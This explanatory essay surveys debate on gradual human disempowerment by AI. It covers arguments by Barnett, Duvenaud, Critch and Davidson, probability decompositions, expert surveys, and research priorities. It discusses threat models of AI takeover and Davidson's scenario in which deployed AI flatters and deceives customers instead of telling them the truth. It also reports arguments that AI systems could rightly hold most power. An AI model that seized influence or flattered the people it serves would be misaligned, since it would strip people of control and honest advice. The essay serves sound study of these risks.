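Barnett compares humanity's loss of control to the decline of the aristocracy, which few people today regret. He says individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. Humans could likewise grow richer by trading with AI systems while their share of power shrank. The AIs might also have interests that matter morally. We think it is good for children to grow up and pursue their own goals, as long as they do so peacefully and lawfully, and Barnett would extend the same freedom to AI.

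Millidge and Duvenaud treat the same history as a warning because they focus on what happened to the aristocrats, while Barnett considers everyone. His argument works only if AI systems can enjoy their gains, as factory workers and shopkeepers could enjoy their new prosperity. If AI systems feel nothing, nobody benefits from what humans lose. A duke who lost his privileges also remained a member of society, and his grandchildren could become engineers. People may have no comparable way to join a civilisation of machines.

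Ian Turner, another participant, asked what people could offer in trade once machines did everything better, and what "lawfully" would mean when AI systems were far stronger than any court. Barnett answered that people would still have property to trade, and that each of us already depends on the law for protection from a society that could easily overpower us. Turner then asked whether chimpanzees could ever have used a legal mechanism to keep humans out of their habitat. Even if Barnett is right that people would be safe, it doesn't follow that the AIs' own lives would be worth having.

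Even AI systems with feelings might not create much value. In the discussion of Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), one critic argued that almost all moral value will come from deliberate attempts to create it, and very little as a by-product of economic activity. If so, a universe full of successful AI companies could be nearly worthless unless some of them were trying to do good. A participant in an earlier discussion, *Are we confident that superintelligent artificial intelligence disempowering humans would be bad?*, called human values a decent bet for an impartially good future, at least compared with goals picked at random. But AI systems trained on human writing wouldn't have random goals, so this comparison may overstate the advantage of human values.

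Keeping humans in control could also be catastrophic. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future in which people own vast numbers of digital minds and treat them like any other software. If those minds can suffer, people could keep all their influence and still make the future much worse than it might have been. But if digital minds had the vote and multiplied quickly, they would soon outnumber human voters, and on views that give human values special importance, almost everything worthwhile could disappear. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom suggest in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that some digital minds might have stronger moral claims to scarce resources than people do, so the world could become better overall while people got less.

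Bales argues that it might be fair for AI systems with moral standing to have most of the influence once they formed the majority, but that this doesn't mean people should create such a society. Someone could therefore oppose gradual disempowerment today and still think it would be wrong to reverse it later by force.

Even the word "humanity" can mislead, because Nesov includes future minds that were never biological, as long as they develop out of human civilisation and people would accept them, on reflection, as a good part of its future. One reply to a commenter on his post gives an extreme example, in which a stingy superintelligence might let everyone die and later recreate humanity from genetic data and the contents of the internet. The future of humanity would survive in this sense, even though everyone now alive would have died.

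### Two meanings of existential risk

Barnett complained that "disempowerment" covers two very different futures, one in which people receive less than 1% of the world's income but live well, and one in which they are permanently poor and oppressed. He thinks the first is acceptable and more or less what will happen by default, and that the second is much worse and less likely. He warned that a writer can give evidence for some form of disempowerment and then describe the result as though it had to be the terrible one. He made these points in a 2024 comment on Chris Leong's post about *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung.

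Dung replied that he had meant the second future, mainly perpetual oppression or extinction, though he considered both significant. He agreed that he could have been clearer. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the two futures but describe both in the language of existential catastrophe, so a reader can easily take an argument about the comfortable future as evidence for the deadly one.

The label "existential catastrophe" can also lead people to overlook partial losses. MacAskill and Assadi describe a world government that would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero but make the whole future 5% less valuable. The expected value of the future would be 95% of what it could be with the government and 99% without it. A person who cared only about avoiding existential catastrophe would choose the government and do more harm than good. Likewise, a loss of human influence that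 made the future a third worse might not be drastic enough to count as existential but could still matter more than a small risk of extinction.

The argument from lost potential is therefore an answer to Roger and Greenblatt, but it replaces a claim about what would kill people with a claim about what makes a future good. Evidence about wages, waste heat or war can't settle the second claim. Two forecasters could agree about every event of the next thousand years and still put the existential risk from gradual disempowerment at 1% and 60%, because only one of them thinks it would be an existential catastrophe if everybody lived well but something other than humanity owned the galaxies.

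## How much should gradual disempowerment weigh in risk estimates?

A single percentage for the risk from gradual disempowerment combines three judgments: how likely people are to lose their influence, how likely the loss is to be permanent, and how likely a permanent loss is to end in extinction or ruin. The total risk is the product of the three:

*P*(influence lost) × *P*(permanent, if lost) × *P*(extinction or ruin, if permanent).

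Suppose two forecasters both give the first two factors 50%. One shares Greenblatt's doubts about the final step and gives the third factor 2%, while the other gives it 50%. The first forecaster's total is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.5%. The second's is 12.5%, which is 25 times as much, although they agree on the first two factors.

Halving any of the three factors halves the total, but the third causes most of the disagreement because opinions about it differ so widely. Someone who doubts that AI will replace most workers might cut the first factor from 50% to 20%, but people who have thought hard about the final step put the third anywhere from a few per cent to near certainty.

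A forecaster has to estimate each factor assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying the chance of disempowerment by the chance of permanent disempowerment across all possible futures double-counts the doubt about whether disempowerment will happen at all. The second factor, the chance that disempowerment is permanent once it happens, must also include worlds where people die out before anyone learns whether they would have recovered, since extinction makes any loss permanent.

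A critic should also allow for being wrong. Suppose she is 90% sure that the third factor is 2%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the proponents are right and it is 50%. Her estimate for that factor should then be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50%, or 6.8%, which brings the total to 1.7%. That is more than three times the total she would get by ignoring the proponents' view, so she can keep a very low estimate only if she is very confident in it.

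### What the third factor includes

If the argument from lost potential is right and permanent loss of control is itself ruin, the third factor is 100% and the total is 25%.

Other positions fall in between. Suppose 2% of permanently disempowered worlds end in extinction, and in 30% of the others people live comfortably while AI systems spend nearly all the reachable resources on something worthless. Someone who counts both outcomes as ruin would put the third factor at 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.30, or about 31%.

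| What counts as ruin | Third factor | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, on a critic's estimate | 2% | 0.5% |
| Extinction, on a proponent's estimate | 50% | 12.5% |
| Extinction at 2%, plus worlds where people live well but nearly everything else goes to waste | 31% | 7.9% |
| Any permanent loss of control | 100% | 25% |

A reader who sees only "8%" can't tell whether the forecaster expects anyone to die. Averaging the rows wouldn't help, because the forecasters are answering different questions. It would be more useful if each published two numbers, one for extinction and one for everything else they regard as ruin.

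Comparisons with AI takeover have the same problem. People who study takeover often treat the seizure of power as the catastrophe, whether or not anyone survives it, but Greenblatt puts the chance of literal extinction after a takeover at about 25%. An earlier forecasting project defined existential catastrophe by a collapse in population. One commenter thought this definition covered only about a quarter of the catastrophes he expected from AI takeover, because whoever won would probably keep some people alive.

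So if takeover has a 10% chance, it has roughly a 2.5% chance of causing extinction. That is 5 times the critic's 0.5% for gradual disempowerment, not 20 times. If losing control is enough to count in both cases, gradual disempowerment is the more likely danger, at 25% against 10%. A critic could reply, perhaps correctly, that losing control to a hostile AI is worse than losing it to indifferent institutions. But requiring deaths for one danger and only lost control for the other biases the ranking.

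### Risk that arrives through a takeover

Disempowerment can also raise the total by making some other catastrophe more likely. Suppose it has a 40% chance of happening, and that misaligned AI systems seize power in 10% of worlds where people keep their influence and 20% of worlds where they lose it. The total risk of takeover is

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%.

If people never lost their influence, the risk would be 10%, so disempowerment adds 4 of the 14 percentage points. If 5% of the disempowered worlds without a takeover also end in ruin, perhaps from heat or hunger, that adds another 1.6 points (0.4 × 0.8 × 5%).

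| Route to ruin | Chance |
|---|---|
| Takeovers that would have happened anyway | 10% |
| Extra takeovers because people had lost their influence | 4% |
| Ruin after lost influence, with no takeover | 1.6% |
| Total | 15.6% |

(The table treats every takeover as ruin, to keep the arithmetic simple.)

An analyst could easily get a much larger total by mistakenly adding overlapping estimates. A specialist in AI takeover might put the chance of a takeover at 14%. A specialist in gradual disempowerment might put the chance that people lose their influence and then come to ruin at 9.6%. That figure includes the 8% of worlds with both disempowerment and a takeover, and the 1.6% where ruin follows disempowerment without a takeover. Both estimates are correct, but their sum, 23.6%, counts the 8% twice.

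The benefits of prevention overlap in a similar way. Preventing all disempowerment would cut the total risk from 15.6% to 10%. Preventing all takeovers would cut it to 2%, because 5% of disempowered worlds would still come to ruin. These reductions, of 5.6 and 13.6 points, add up to more than the whole risk because either policy would prevent the 4 points of extra takeovers. Researchers working on either problem could truthfully claim credit for those points, but a funder shouldn't add their claims together.

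Douglas's remark that gradual disempowerment makes takeover more likely supports the 4 points but not the 1.6. Duvenaud's forecast supports the same figure. In his August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said the most likely future is one where people become partly disempowered and then fail at alignment, unless a much faster takeover comes first. A participant in the discussion of Davidson's essay gave a reason to expect this. Even a fairly serious alignment failure might not be catastrophic while people are economically indispensable, because AI systems that harmed people would also damage an economy the systems depended on, but the same failure could be fatal once people are no longer needed.

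This kind of weight is easier to defend than the other because it doesn't require a new cause of death, but it depends on how high the risk of takeover already is. If alignment work had already cut that risk to 1%, and disempowerment still doubled it, the extra risk would be 0.4 points instead of 4. Someone confident that alignment will succeed therefore has little reason to worry about disempowerment on these grounds.

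The calculation also assumes that lost influence causes the additional takeovers. A reckless race between AI companies might produce both hasty automation and badly aligned AI. Takeovers would then be more common in disempowered worlds even if disempowerment had no effect on them. If the race explained half of the difference between 10% and 20%, preventing disempowerment would reduce the risk by only 2 percentage points. Nobody has data that could separate the two explanations.

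### Published estimates

Andrew Critch has published the most specific figure for a gradual route. In 2024 he gave a 50% chance of extinction through industrial dehumanization, in which a machine economy grows until it no longer depends on people. He gave a separate 35% chance of extinction from losing control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, which would have roughly the full range of human abilities.

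| Critch's forecast in 2024 | Chance | When most of the risk falls | When the last people die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction after losing control of an early AGI | 35% | Before 2030 (28 points) | Before 2040 |
| Extinction by industrial dehumanization | 50% | 2030 to 2040 (40 points) | 2040 to 2050 |
| Survival | 15% | | |

The dates in the third column are when extinction becomes unavoidable, which Critch says can be years before it is complete. In the discussion of *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he explained that the 35% includes any industrial extinction that follows a loss of control. The two routes therefore don't overlap, so the two figures can be added, and his 50% excludes any part that disempowerment plays in causing a takeover.

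The 50% is a share of all futures, including the 35% in which people have already lost control. Among the other 65%, industrial dehumanization kills everyone in 50 ÷ 65, or about 77%. A product of probabilities can't be larger than any one of them, so Critch must put each of the three factors at 77% or more. If he gave the first two 90% each, the third would have to be about 95%. That is an extremely confident forecast of the final step, and he supports it with his judgment of people and industry rather than a calculation. He also asks readers to treat his estimates as something they could help to change. One commenter agreed that the slower danger may be as large as the faster one but gave lower probabilities than he did.

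In August 2025, Duvenaud put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%. That is higher than Critch's 50%, but it covers a much broader outcome. Duvenaud defined doom as a world where almost everything he values has been destroyed, though people might not be dead. In one of his examples, somebody has forced people to become poor digital copies that no computer ever runs.

Wiblin asked Duvenaud what his 70% to 80% estimate would be if a lively future full of intelligent beings counted as good, even if people today wouldn't find it beautiful. Duvenaud lowered it to 5% or 10%, for the chance that a single stable power takes over and gets its values mostly wrong. So at least 60 percentage points of his original estimate depend on a judgment about which futures are good. People might die out in the lively future too, so the lower figure is not an estimate of human extinction. Duvenaud said he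 would almost count it as doom if he, his family and most of humanity died, however interesting their successors were.

Wiblin had asked for a breakdown between sudden and gradual disempowerment, but Duvenaud answered with the combined figure. He gave the general reason for his pessimism that every kind of animal has had to either evolve into something unrecognisable or die. This suggests that people will be replaced eventually, but it doesn't support a date as early as 2100. A typical mammal species lasts around a million years, and at that rate the chance of dying out in any 75 years is less than one in ten thousand. Nearly all of his 70% to 80% must therefore come from his views about AI.

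Mowshowitz gives no number in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, but his wording implies a high one. He describes gradual disempowerment as the baseline if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, and calls it unlikely that people would survive it for long. American intelligence agencies define "unlikely" as a 20% to 45% chance. By that definition, he would put the chance of the final step at 55% to 80%, though he may have meant something stronger or weaker.

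### What surveys have asked

Early surveys of AI experts didn't separate gradual dangers from sudden ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021) describes one that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran from 2012 to 2014. People in speculative fields such as the philosophy of AI gave about a 20% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, and technical researchers gave about 7%. According to the essay, people who thought the subject was silly may not have answered.

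Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) did separate the routes to catastrophe. It asked researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. The scenario closest to gradual disempowerment was one in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence over the future. This scenario excluded cases where AI systems also seized power, to avoid double counting.

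An answer to that question can't serve as the third factor, because it is the probability of this scenario given that a catastrophe happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher puts the total risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and attributes 15% of that risk to this scenario. The scenario then has a 3% chance of happening. If the same researcher thinks permanent disempowerment without a takeover has a 25% chance, the third factor is 3 ÷ 25, or 12%. If they instead thought it had a 5% chance, the third factor would be 60%. The survey's definition also makes the conversion harder, since losing "some" influence might be much less than disempowerment.

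MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts on 24 risks, including one related to gradual disempowerment, the loss of human agency and autonomy as people delegate important decisions to AI. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the others' answers. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks. They gave every risk, including the loss of agency, more than a 5% chance even if organisations made practical efforts to reduce it.

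The experts were especially pessimistic about structural dangers. They ranked competition between developers and the centralisation of power among the five risks likely to cause the worst harm, and their estimate for centralisation stayed above 10% even with the practical efforts. One expert called centralisation perhaps the hardest risk to reduce, because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to benefit from it.

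But MIT counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, did more than $100 billion of damage, or caused democratic norms to collapse. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, and extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people as the million in MIT's example. The results are a reason to take the loss of human agency seriously in the next few years, but they don't show whether it would be permanent or how it would end.

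The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of its expert panel in May and June. The questions covered harmful AI incidents, losses from cybercrime, whether any of the ten largest economies would slide into authoritarianism, and whether a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. The question about authoritarianism comes closest to the political part of gradual disempowerment, though a country can lose its democracy while humans still run it.

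The institute also asked forecasters to make many of their forecasts under different assumptions about how fast AI would progress. Comparing the answers partly shows how much risk rapid progress would add, just as comparing 10% with 20% in the example above shows how much disempowerment adds. Forecasters could estimate the takeover risk with and without disempowerment in the same way, although they would have no more evidence about its causes than anyone else.

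The survey question closest to the total appeared in February 2026. Fifty-nine people due to attend a meeting on existential risk estimated the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25% and the mean 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Several respondents interpreted the question differently. One put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another counted disempowerment only if few or no human values survived. Because the question joins the two outcomes with "or", an answer of 25% could mostly reflect the chance of extinction or mostly the chance of a disempowerment in which people live comfortably.

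A critic also pointed out that the organisers had chosen the guests partly for their shared ideas, and guessed that those guests represented about 30% of the thinking on AI safety and existential risk. The organisers agreed there was some selection but said the guests still disagreed widely.

No survey or forecast published in 2025 or 2026 appears to give a separate probability that gradual disempowerment ends in extinction or ruin. The available estimates combine this risk with others, use a much lower threshold for catastrophe, or come from individuals such as Critch, so there is no consensus estimate for the third factor.

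### Vivid endings and missing ones

Without data, forecasters depend on how plausible an ending seems, and a good story can mislead them. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability. That can't be right, because a break in relations after an invasion is still a break in relations. But the invasion gave people a reason for the break and made it easier to imagine.

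The story of the monkeys who sell their forest could have this effect on a reader. It gives a cause for each step, so by the end, going broke seems more likely than it did at the start. Some of that increase is reasonable. A reader who believed, like Roger, that no such route existed has learned of a possible one and should raise their estimate.

Leaving the ending open causes the opposite error. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues gave people a list of reasons why a car might fail to start, ending with "all other problems", and asked how often each was the cause. When the researchers left some major reasons off the list, people should have moved the missing share to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. A critic who finds hunger, heat and war each unlikely may similarly give too little weight to endings nobody has described yet.

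How much the missing endings add depends on whether they need the same thing to go wrong. Suppose there are six routes from permanent disempowerment to extinction, each with a 3% chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 17%.

Now suppose that all six need nobody with power to step in and protect people, that this has a 10% chance, and that each route then has a 30% chance. Each still has a 3% chance overall, but the chance that at least one happens is

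0.10 × (1 − 0.70⁶) ≈ 9%.

In the second case, adding more routes could not raise the total above 10%, because they would all depend on the same failure to protect people. A proponent who wants a higher figure has to show that this failure is more likely.

The real routes are probably somewhere in between. Extinction through hunger would require every rich owner and government to refuse help, while extinction through heat or war would require only a failure to agree. Despite these differences, wise and powerful AI advisers could make all of these failures less likely, and a general loss of concern for people would make them all more likely. A third factor of a few per cent for extinction without a takeover is therefore easier to defend than either a tiny fraction of one per cent or 50%, though the reasoning is too rough to rule out 10% or more.

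A participant in the discussion of Davidson's essay had heard gradual disempowerment described as "indefinite pessimism", and offered the phrase as a partial defence. Misaligned AI is a specific reason to expect disaster, so one can doubt whether it will happen. People's loss of usefulness is a reason to expect many kinds of trouble, though it is less clear what form the trouble would take. This supports a wider range of estimates and a higher probability of ruin in the broad sense. It gives less support to a high probability of extinction, because extinction is only one kind of trouble.

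### Where effort should go

80,000 Hours is "very uncertain" about how likely the various gradual disempowerment scenarios are, and finds them hard to separate from the risk of power-seeking AI and from questions about the moral status of digital minds. It calls its profile of the topic "exploratory", but thinks more people should try to clarify the problem and that some should probably focus on it.

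The profile lists four reasons why someone might not consider the problem pressing. If people avoid the other dangers from AI, advanced systems may help them solve this one, which would lower the first or second factor. AI systems that aren't scheming may be very unlikely to contribute to an existential catastrophe, which would lower the third. Disempowerment might not be a catastrophe at all, which also affects the third factor because it depends on how catastrophe is defined. Finally, there may be no good solutions, which doesn't change the size of the risk but could be the best reason to work on something else.

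An additional researcher can do more good working on a smaller risk if fewer people already work on it. Suppose that takeover has a 10% chance of causing catastrophe and 1,000 people work on it, while gradual disempowerment has a 1% chance and 20 people work on it. If the value of one more person is the size of the risk divided by the number of people already working on it, that person is five times as valuable on gradual disempowerment. Gradual disempowerment is then the better choice unless progress on it is more than five times as hard. These figures are invented, and the real number of people working on gradual disempowerment is especially hard to count because research on democracy or inequality might also help.

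Duvenaud made a similar comparison when Wiblin asked him how the problem ranked. He used to lead a team at Anthropic that tested AI systems for misalignment, and he is still very worried about an acute loss of control. He said standard research on that risk is, in absolute terms, "massively underinvested in". He thinks the question of how to align a whole civilisation gets even less investment relative to its importance, but is far harder to make progress on.

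He also said that in one sense the problem isn't neglected, because hardly anyone opposes better institutions. He thinks the neglected work is designing institutions with the help of AI language models, on the assumption that those institutions might determine whether the future is good at all. On the numbers above, a person should choose this work over alignment research if they think it is only twice as hard, but not if they think it is ten times as hard.

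Critch acts on his own estimates more directly. He considers industrial dehumanization more likely and more neglected than an early loss of control, so he spends most of his time on his healthcare company and about a day or a day and a half each week on the control problem. He hopes that strong industries serving people, such as medicine, will lobby to keep the economy serving them. A commenter asked how those industries could keep their influence if people had no economic, political or military power to back them. Critch answered that people must keep some of that power to avoid extinction, and he put humanity's chance of doing so at about 15%. His plan relies on the human influence it is meant to preserve, so it would have to work before people lost most of that influence.

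Those at the February 2026 meeting had somewhat different priorities. Of the 59 attendees, 43 wanted more effort on preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, the attendees leaned very slightly towards less effort on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, almost entirely because of those who expected AGI after 2032. The answers suggest rising concern about the risks of obedient AI, though mostly about a few people gaining power rather than about gradual disempowerment.

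Davidson ranks gradual disempowerment below both power-seeking AI and coups by people using AI. His tenfold gap refers to a narrow case, in which all humans lose power even though researchers have solved the technical problem of alignment. If extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI had a 20% chance, this case would have a 2% chance. The chance of extinction would be lower still, because people could lose all their power and survive. If losing all power had a 5% chance of leading to extinction, for instance, the overall chance of extinction from this case would be 0.1%.

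Before settling on that ranking, Davidson tried in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* to imagine how the narrow case could come about. In his scenario, AI companies know how to build truthful systems but stop offering them, because a truthful AI might criticise the company and customers prefer flattery. The companies then deceive themselves about what they are selling, until even their owners have no honest adviser. A minority still wants the truth and invests wisely, but it holds less than 1% of the world's wealth and is outvoted on how to use the stars. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still doubted that it was a large risk, since employees would have strong reasons to want truthful AI and companies could use it internally without selling it.

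Davidson had asked whether gradual disempowerment was about as plausible as power-seeking AI or a coup. Krueger objected that this bar was too high, and that the scenario only needed to be plausible enough to be worth considering. He also thought it a very weak criticism to say that the scenarios rely on misalignment, because he regards today's AI systems as already misaligned. Davidson conceded the point about the bar and edited his essay to qualify the claim.

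The two standards suit different decisions. A person choosing a single career needs a ranking, and Davidson's is useful for that even if gradual disempowerment comes third. A society with thousands of researchers can study several dangers at once, so Krueger's test is closer to right for it. Even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths among people now alive. But Krueger's test can't show how many of those researchers should work on gradual disempowerment, and almost any danger with a coherent story would pass it.

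Davidson would also leave much of the work until later. He thinks preparing for a takeover or a coup is urgent because either might be unstoppable by the time anyone noticed it, whereas people could study a gradual decline as it happened, with help from more powerful AI. If a researcher ten years from now would be five times as effective as one today, waiting would be better unless there was more than an 80% chance that it would be too late, since a 20% chance of achieving five times as much is worth the same as acting now.

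The main reason to think that waiting might leave it too late to act is that a disempowerment spiral can pass the point of no return while people still seem to have most of their capacity to respond. Duvenaud holds that forecasting, government and coordination all have to become much more reliable before it is obvious that nobody gains by listening to humans. Some of that work, such as finding out which institutions depend on human cooperation, may also be easier while those institutions still depend on it. Davidson's argument for waiting is stronger for problems that later researchers could solve by understanding more than for problems that would require the public or its government to overrule somebody.
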